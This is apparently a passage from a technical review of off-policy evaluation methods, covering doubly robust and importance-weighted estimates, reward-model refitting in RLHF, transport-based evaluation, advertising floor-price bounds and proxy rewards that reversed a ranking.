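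*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) shows how rare, very large weights affect a doubly robust estimate. Suppose the average weight in a log is below 0.1 with probability 99 percent, and every residual lies between 0.1 and 0.2. In those logs the correction is at most 0.02, so the estimate keeps nearly all the error of the reward predictions. Since the weights average 1 over all possible logs, they must average at least 90 in the remaining 1 percent. If the correction is uncorrelated with the error of the reward predictions, the variance of the estimate is then at least 0.77, which is very large for a value between 0 and 1.

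Three recent methods are designed to work despite this problem. Only doubly robust preference optimization has a regret bound. Off-policy corrected reward modelling has a bound on the reward model's loss, and transport-based evaluation estimates the value of one policy.

### Reweighting the reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to preferences between answers of an initial model, then train the language model to score highly on it. As training proceeds, the language model's answers become less like those the reward model learned from. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) pause training at intervals and, without collecting new labels, refit the reward model to the original preferences, weighting each pair by the product of its two whole-answer ratios.

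Their theorem assumes that no weight exceeds $W$ and no single prediction has a loss above $C$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the refitted model's expected loss on the current policy's answers exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

$$4W\,\mathfrak R_n+W\,C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\mathfrak R_n$ measures how well the class of reward models could fit random noise on $n$ pairs. In their experiments $n$ was 278,496, so the second term is $0.0051\,WC$ at $\delta=0.05$. It exceeds $C$, and the bound becomes empty, once $W$ is above about 194. Two answers of 200 tokens with the ratios above give a weight of 300 million. The proof also treats the current policy as fixed, although that policy learned from a reward model fitted to the same labels, which is the dependence that ruined the estimated error for a model trained on its own log.

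Even a small loss would not bound regret, and Ackermann and colleagues point out that their result does not imply convergence to the best policy. In the language experiments, they raised the weights to the power 0.001, which reduces a weight of 300 million to 1.02, so they refitted the model on almost equally weighted data.

On a task of summarizing online posts, with a larger reward model standing in for human judges, a one-billion-parameter language model beat the reference summaries 62.9 percent of the time after standard training and 73.6 percent after two refits. Much of this gain may have come from also penalizing distance from the latest policy, instead of the initial one, at each stage. In a separate comparison with a single run per method, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 percent, and the full method reached 68.6 percent with one refit and 71.7 percent with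 two.

### Doubly robust preference optimization

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, estimate the win rate of a policy against the reference model that wrote both logged answers. Let $\hat g$ be a model of the preference probability, $z$ the label (1 if the person preferred the first answer), and $w_1$ and $w_2$ the two answers' weights under the new policy. Each pair contributes the predicted win rate of the new policy against the two logged answers, plus

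$$\tfrac12\,(w_1-w_2)\,\big(z-\hat g(x,y_1,y_2)\big).$$

This correction has the form of a difference weight times a residual. A comparison adds no correction if the new policy raises the probability of both answers by the same factor. Using each pair in both orders lowers the variance.

The estimate converges to the true win rate if either the preference model or the estimated reference probabilities are correct. Xu and colleagues checked this on generated film reviews, where the true win rate was 0.681. The error still became small as the log grew when they either used random numbers as the preference model or used the wrong language model as the reference. When both were wrong, the error hardly shrank beyond 800 pairs.

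The method then chooses the policy with the highest estimate, minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference. Compared with the best policy in the class, its regret in win rate is at most of order

$$\beta+\sqrt{\frac vn}+\frac vn+\varepsilon_\mu\,\varepsilon_g ,$$

where $v$ measures the complexity of the class, $\varepsilon_\mu$ is the relative error of the estimated reference probabilities and $\varepsilon_g$ is the error of the preference model. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, there is a similar bound for expected reward, with the reward model's error in place of $\varepsilon_g$. The corresponding bound for standard reinforcement learning contains the reward model's error by itself, and the one for direct preference optimization, which trains on preferences without a separate reward model, contains $\varepsilon_\mu$ by itself.

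For whole answers, though, $\varepsilon_\mu$ is rarely small. An estimate that is 1 percent too high on each of 200 tokens is too high by a factor of 7.3 on the whole answer, so $\varepsilon_\mu$ is 6.3 and multiplying by it makes the bound worse. The product helps when the developer has the exact reference model, because the product is then zero.

This is a true regret bound, but it does not yield a number for a particular log, because it assumes a constant limit on the weights of every policy in the class and includes that limit in the unstated factor. The complexity $v$ of a large neural network would also make $v/n$ far greater than 1. In practice Xu and colleagues clip the weights, which adds a bias that the theorem does not account for. When another language model judged the results, their method's summaries beat those of seven variants of direct preference optimization between 57.5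 and 98.5 percent of the time. On a dialogue task, the version of their method that uses the Bradley–Terry model beat standard reinforcement learning in 57 percent of comparisons and roughly tied with direct preference optimization.

### Matching answers by meaning

Xiang and colleagues do not use probabilities. They take a limited set of human-labelled answers from an old model and a set of unlabelled answers from a new one. They place all the answers in one space using an embedding, a function that turns text into a list of numbers so that similar texts lie close together. They then use optimal transport to choose weights for the labelled answers that minimize the total distance needed to move that weight onto the new answers.

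Because the weights on the labelled answers are free to vary, the plan with the smallest total distance assigns each new answer's share of the weight to the nearest labelled answer. The implemented version spreads each share over several nearby labelled answers. The estimated value is the average prediction for the new answers plus the weighted average of the labelled residuals. The weights are never negative and sum to 1, so no residual can dominate the way it does with whole-answer ratios.

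The method assumes that residuals change gradually across the embedding space, and that the old model produces answers in every region where the new model does. The first assumption resembles the smoothness assumption of Khan and colleagues, but applies to answers instead of contexts. Under both assumptions, the estimate converges to the true value. The part of the error that depends on the number of labels $n$ shrinks like $n^{-1/d_0}$, where $d_0$ is roughly the number of dimensions that the embedded answers actually occupy. If $d_0$ is 10, halving that part takes 1,024 times as many labels. The estimate also converges if the predictions become accurate for every answer, whatever the weights.

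Xiang and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beat a pool of opponents in Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers. The transport method had an average error of 0.029 when its predictor was a majority vote of small language models. The error was 0.130 for a doubly robust estimate with weights from a trained classifier, and 0.153 for a much larger language model acting as the only judge. Replacing the embedding with simple word counts raised the transport method's error to 0.114, slightly worse than the doubly robust estimate's 0.105 with the same word counts. The theory gives rates of convergence but no confidence interval, so an analyst comparing two policies gets two estimates without a margin of error for the regret.

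### When users choose the model

When people pick their own language model, usage logs often omit something that affects both their choice and their rating. For example, a reader who likes short summaries may choose a terse model and also rate it generously. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) show that a small experiment with randomly assigned models, combined with reruns of each model on stored prompts, is enough to determine every model's average rating. The experiment shows how people rate a given answer to a given prompt, and the reruns show which answers each model gives.

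The result requires that a model's answer depend only on the recorded prompt and chance. This rules out long conversations in which the user's unrecorded aims shape later turns. The experiment must also contain the kinds of answers that the reruns produce. The large usage log is then optional and is used only to reduce the error. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of using it on summarization and coding tasks, and none was consistently best.

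## Tests on classification data and advertising logs

To check an estimate of regret, researchers need rewards that the log lacks. They have taken these from labelled data, live averages and randomized trials, or worked them out by assuming that people would behave the same way under another policy. The source of the rewards largely determines what a test can prove.

### Classification data with hidden labels

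In a data set of letter images, the context is a description of the image, an action is one of 26 guesses, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. Each image's label determines the reward of all 26 guesses. A researcher can therefore simulate a log by drawing one guess per image and hiding the other rewards. The researcher can still find any policy's true value by counting its correct guesses.

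Dudík and colleagues compared three estimates of a policy's error rate on nine public classification data sets, with 4 to 26 classes and 214 to 20,000 examples. For each data set, they trained a classifier on half of the examples, using all the labels, and treated it as the policy to evaluate. Its error rate on the other half served as the true value. They then simulated 500 logs from that second half by guessing labels uniformly at random. The direct method had a large bias because its linear reward model fitted the data poorly. The importance-weighted and doubly robust estimates were unbiased, as they must be when the logging probabilities are exact, and the doubly robust estimate had the smaller typical error.

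All 500 logs contain the same examples, so these errors come only from the random guesses. If the mean squared residual on the letter data is 0.1 at the policy's guesses, the doubly robust estimate from 10,000 evaluation examples has a typical error of at most $\sqrt{26\times0.1/10{,}000}\approx0.016$. Their Theorem 3.9, which also allows for variation between examples, gives a margin of up to 0.065 at 95 percent confidence. On the smallest data set, with six classes and 107 evaluation examples, the same mean squared residual gives a typical error of at most 0.075 and a margin of 0.48, almost half the scale.

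To test policy choice, Dudík and colleagues randomly split each data set 30 times, using 70 percent for training. They simulated a log from the training data, used it to estimate the reward of every guess, and trained new classifiers on those estimates. On the remaining data, which was fully labelled, the classifiers trained with doubly robust estimates made substantially fewer errors than those trained with importance weighting.

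In this second test they fitted the reward model to the same log they used to choose the policy, which breaks the independence assumption in their theory. They expected the dependence to be weak, and thought that analysts with little data would do the same. The dependence could have made the trained classifiers worse, but it could not have made the reported error rates misleadingly low, because the test examples were not used in training. The experiment therefore supports doubly robust estimates as a training objective, but it doesn't test whether a bound computed on the training log would have held.

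It also doesn't test poor coverage, since uniform guessing gives every action a probability of at least 1/26. Girard and colleagues varied coverage in simulated problems where they could compute each policy's exact value. They trained their pessimistic method and three standard ones on the same logs, and found that the pessimistic method did especially well when coverage was poor or the model was misspecified.

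### Intervals compared with the truth

Dudík and colleagues also had 1.2 million page views from a search engine that chose whether to put a web link, a news item or a film result first. They used a million of them to fit the reward model and divided the rest into ten test sets of 20,000. The true value of the logging policy is its average reward, so they used each method to estimate that value.

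| Method | Estimate divided by true value | Standard deviation across test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 0.995 | 0.041 |
| Direct method | 1.213 | 0.010 |
| Doubly robust | 0.974 | 0.039 |

The direct method's estimate was 21 percent too high, and its spread, the smallest of any method, did not reveal the error. The doubly robust average was 0.026 too low, with a standard error of 0.012. An ordinary 95 percent interval extends 0.024 on either side and narrowly misses the true value. The margin in Theorem 3.9 would be at least 0.047, which is wide enough to include it. Dudík and colleagues attribute the error to slightly inaccurate logging probabilities. The test was easy for importance weighting because a policy's weights on its own log are all close to 1. They had no true value for the other policy they evaluated.

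*Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits* (2019) ran a larger test, with 2,400 intervals, 60 on each of 40 data sets. Intervals based on a normal approximation again contained the true value too rarely, between 90.0 and 92.3 percent of the time instead of the intended 95 percent. Intervals based on the binomial distribution, which use the largest possible weight and are valid at any sample size, contained it more often than required and were wider.

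*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* gives an example of a narrow interval around a wrong value. The task is to classify patches of forest by tree cover, with seven possible types. The policy's true value, computed from the labels, was 0.729, but the direct method's interval ran from 0.679 to 0.688. Importance weighting and the doubly robust estimate gave intervals about six times as wide, and both contained the true value.

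The paper reports the same pattern on click records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion retailer, but the evidence there is weaker. The direct method's interval, from 0.00438 to 0.00474, excludes the true click rate of 0.00420. However, the sample has only about 10,000 impressions. If the true rate comes from that sample, it is based on about 42 clicks and has a standard error of about 0.0006, which is larger than the direct method's apparent error. The importance-weighted intervals contain 0.00420, but they are about 0.008 wide, nearly twice the click rate.

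### Reserve prices in advertising auctions

The reserve price, or floor, is the lowest price at which a website will sell an advertising slot. Raising it can increase what the winner pays, but can also leave the slot unsold. In *Support-aware offline policy selection for advertising marketplaces*, Shekhar and Howard (2026) compared 19 floor policies on public auction logs from the advertising company iPinYou. One was the existing policy, and the other 18 never lowered a floor.

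For each auction the log contains the highest bid $b$ and the payment $p$. If the slot was sold, the study takes the payment under a new floor $f$ to be

$$\max(p,f)\ \text{ if } b\ge f,\qquad 0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose the highest bid was 100 and the winner paid 60. A floor of 80 raises the payment to 80, while a floor of 110 reduces it to zero. This rule gives a payment for every floor, so the study needs neither importance weights nor a reward model. But it assumes that every bidder would have bid the same amount under the new floors.

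A localized bound in the paper concerns auctions near the threshold at which a policy changes the outcome. Take the share $q$ of auctions closest to that threshold, and let $r(q)$ be the distance needed to collect them. The estimate $\hat\Delta_q$ uses only these auctions. For all $M$ policies together, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it differs from the true relative gain $\Delta$ by at most

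$$C\,\frac{B}{v_0}\left(\sqrt{\frac{q\ln(2M/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{n}\right)+\frac{L\,r(q)}{v_0},$$

where $B$ is the largest possible payment and $v_0$ the average payment under the existing floors. The share $q$ enters in the same way as the disagreement $\rho$ in the earlier localized bounds. The last term covers the auctions left out, and $L$ limits how much they can matter as the distance grows.

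The bound cannot be computed for the iPinYou logs because $C$ is an unspecified constant and $L$ is unknown. The auctions left out may account for much of the gain, since even when the bid is far above the new floor, the payment rises if the old payment was below that floor.

The theorem explains why even a huge log may not be enough to distinguish between similar price floors. The main log, from the second season of a bidding competition, has 53 million auctions, but the median number within one price unit of a policy's floor was 225, and within ten units it was 6,757. For a typical pair of policies, only about 25,000 auctions (0.046 percent) fell in the region that separates them.

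### From 19 floor policies to two

Shekhar and Howard chose between policies with a different bound, computed from daily results. The leading policy raised the floor to the 75th percentile of existing positive floors whenever the highest bid exceeded the old floor by at least 100. Under the payment rule above, it increased total payments by 47.66 percent. Its lower bound was 40.71 percent, after a union bound over the 19 policies and a penalty for unsold slots. Shekhar and Howard discarded the 17 policies whose upper bounds were below 40.71 percent. The only other remaining policy raised all positive floors below the 75th percentile to that level, and had a lower bound of 28.57 percent.

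The lower bound of 40.71 percent relies on a normal approximation with only seven daily figures. The published results imply a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points and almost no penalty for unsold slots. Student's t distribution is the usual choice for so few days because it allows for uncertainty in the standard error. Using it would raise the multiplier on the standard error from 3.0 to about 4.9 and lower the bound to about 36 percent.

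Treating the auctions as independent would have given a far narrower margin. If the change in payment per auction had a standard deviation of three times the average payment, 53 million independent auctions would give a standard error of 0.04 percentage points, less than a fiftieth of the standard error based on daily variation. When Shekhar and Howard applied the policy unchanged to 10.6 million auctions from the next season, the estimated gain was 43.87 percent. The difference of 3.8 points is within the margin of about 7 points based on daily variation, but it is about 90 times the standard error that assumes independent auctions.

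The calculation gives similar answers in two seasons, but the second result doesn't test the assumption about bids, because both calculations keep the logged bids. Neither the 40.71 percent bound nor the 43.87 percent gain therefore measures live revenue. If bidders responded to the higher prices by bidding less or leaving, a fall in payments of about a third from the predicted level would erase the whole gain. Shekhar and Howard estimate that the leading policy is sure to stay ahead of its competitor only if bidders' reactions change the comparison by less than about 6 percentage points.

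Bidders are especially likely to react this way to this policy, because it uses the highest bid to decide whether to raise the floor. The seller would have to see the bid before setting the floor, and a bidder could avoid the higher floor by bidding slightly less. The study recommends a live test of the policy and does not claim that it is ready for use.

### Choosing whom to treat

Many organizations can treat only part of a population, such as the 20 percent of customers most likely to respond to an offer. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) tests how well six methods estimate the value of policies that choose whom to treat under such a limit. The benchmark uses five data sets with simulated logging policies that give every action a probability of at least 0.02, so no importance weight exceeds 50.

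In two of the data sets, a formula generates the outcomes, so each policy's reference value is exact. The other three come from randomized trials of job training and marketing, where the reference value is an importance-weighted estimate. The table shows how often two of the methods chose the policy with the highest reference value when all candidates shared one log, collected by a policy that did not favour any of them.

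| Reference value | Number of candidates | Direct method | Importance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Estimated from a trial | 3 | 51% | 60% |
| Exact | 6 | 55% | 24% |
| Estimated from a trial | 7 | 20% | 38% |

The direct method did better than importance weighting when judged against exact values, but worse when judged against trial estimates. Li suspects that the second result comes from shared noise. The trial estimate and the importance-weighted estimate use the same people and the same kind of weighting, so both may be too high for the same policy.

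A separate test of accuracy supports this explanation. Li recomputed the trial estimates on people who were not in the simulated logs. The direct method, which had not been the most accurate on any of the three trials, became the most accurate on all three. Measured errors rose by 48 to 114 percent for every method, mostly because the new reference values were noisier. These increases were several times larger than the differences between methods. Li did not repeat the selection test with separate people, so the explanation for the table remains unproven.

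One check uses records of 11,400 pairs of twins. The "treatment" is being the heavier twin, and the reward is survival through the first year. Because the records include both twins' outcomes, each pair supplies a reward for both actions, and the check needs neither a formula nor a weighted reference. Importance weighting had about five times the relative error of the direct method here, compared with twice on the data with exact values. But the twins in a pair are different people, so comparing them measures the effect of birth weight only if they are otherwise interchangeable.

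### Coverage, reuse and estimated probabilities

For each method, Li also checked 2,160 intervals at the 95 percent level against the exact values. The intervals contained the exact value 89 percent of the time for the direct method, 95 percent for the doubly robust estimate and 96 percent for importance weighting. Coverage for importance weighting fell to 89 percent when the logging policy was sharply concentrated and unrelated to the policy being evaluated. This happened even though the weights were limited to 50, as it did for the language models on GSM8K.

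These intervals are much narrower than one with guaranteed coverage at every sample size. Their median width was 12 percent of the policy's value for the direct method and 20 percent for self-normalized weights, which gave the widest intervals. With 2,000 records, rewards between 0 and 1, and weights up to 50, the range term of the empirical Bernstein inequality alone adds 0.26 to each side. This makes the guaranteed interval more than twice as wide as the median interval from self-normalized weights, before adding the variance term.

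When Li trained the policy on the evaluation records, the doubly robust estimate was too high by 23.6 percent and 6.9 percent on the two data sets with exact values. Cross-fitting only the reward model increased the error by 16 to 36 percent across eight problems. Training and testing the policy on separate folds, which estimates the value of the training procedure, reduced the error by 58 to 92 percent. Seven of the eight problems use the same people's characteristics with different simulated outcomes, so the eight results are not independent.

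Estimating the logging probabilities hurt importance weighting more than any other change in the benchmark. With exact probabilities, the bias of importance weighting exceeded 10 percent of the policy's value in 6.3 percent of settings. With estimated probabilities, it did so in 37 to 63 percent of settings. The doubly robust estimate's average error barely changed, from 0.037 to between 0.036 and 0.042. This agrees with the formula of Dudík and colleagues, in which the bias is a product of the reward model's error and the logging model's error. The simulated logging policies were hard to estimate, so estimation might cause less error with a simpler, real policy.

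### A reward that reversed the ranking

A regret bound applies to the reward in the log, which may not be the outcome that matters. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* describes a large online marketplace that used a bandit to choose among about five push notifications. The goal was to increase conversions, such as purchases or bookings, within 30 days. Waiting a month for each reward was impractical, so the bandit learned from a same-day signal.

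The researchers used a randomized log to compare each message's average same-day signal with its conversion rate. The rank correlation was about $-0.8$, so the messages with the strongest same-day signals tended to convert worst. The signal had looked like a good substitute for conversion because users with a stronger signal were also more likely to convert. The researchers concluded that the marketplace should stop using the same-day reward, even though no alternative had shown a significant improvement offline.

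A simulation in the paper shows how both correlations can arise. The messages' conversion rates range from 10 to 30 percent, and the substitute reward equals the conversion plus a bonus that is largest for the worst message. Users who convert still have higher substitute rewards, and the correlation between the substitute reward and conversion is 0.77 across users but $-1$ across messages. A policy that maximizes the substitute reward sends everyone the worst message, so it has zero regret in the substitute reward but a regret of 0.20 in conversions.

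The researchers also produced the reversal on the forest data without adding a bonus by hand. They used a classifier's confidence as the substitute reward and gave rare cover types more weight during training, a common adjustment for unbalanced classes. Without the adjustment, the policy that followed the classifier's confidence was 50 percent more accurate than always naming the most common type, but with the strongest adjustment it was 83 percent less accurate. At the second strongest setting, the correlation was still slightly positive across individual examples but already clearly negative across cover types.

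The evidence from the marketplace is much weaker. Five messages in random order would produce a rank correlation of $-0.8$ or lower about 7 percent of the time, and the researchers call the case an anecdote. In a later test with five messages, they used a reward chosen by their procedure and sent randomly chosen messages to a tenth of users. The messages that did best after one day again ranked in the middle or near the bottom after 25 days, but the differences at 25 days were too small to rank the messages reliably.

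The later test showed no overall gain in the main business measure. The researchers attribute this to the messages working almost equally well in the user group that produced most conversions. In one other group, the trained policy did 43 percent better than random messages, but they call this result exploratory. They did not randomly assign users to policies trained on the old and new rewards, so the test could not show whether changing the reward increased conversions.
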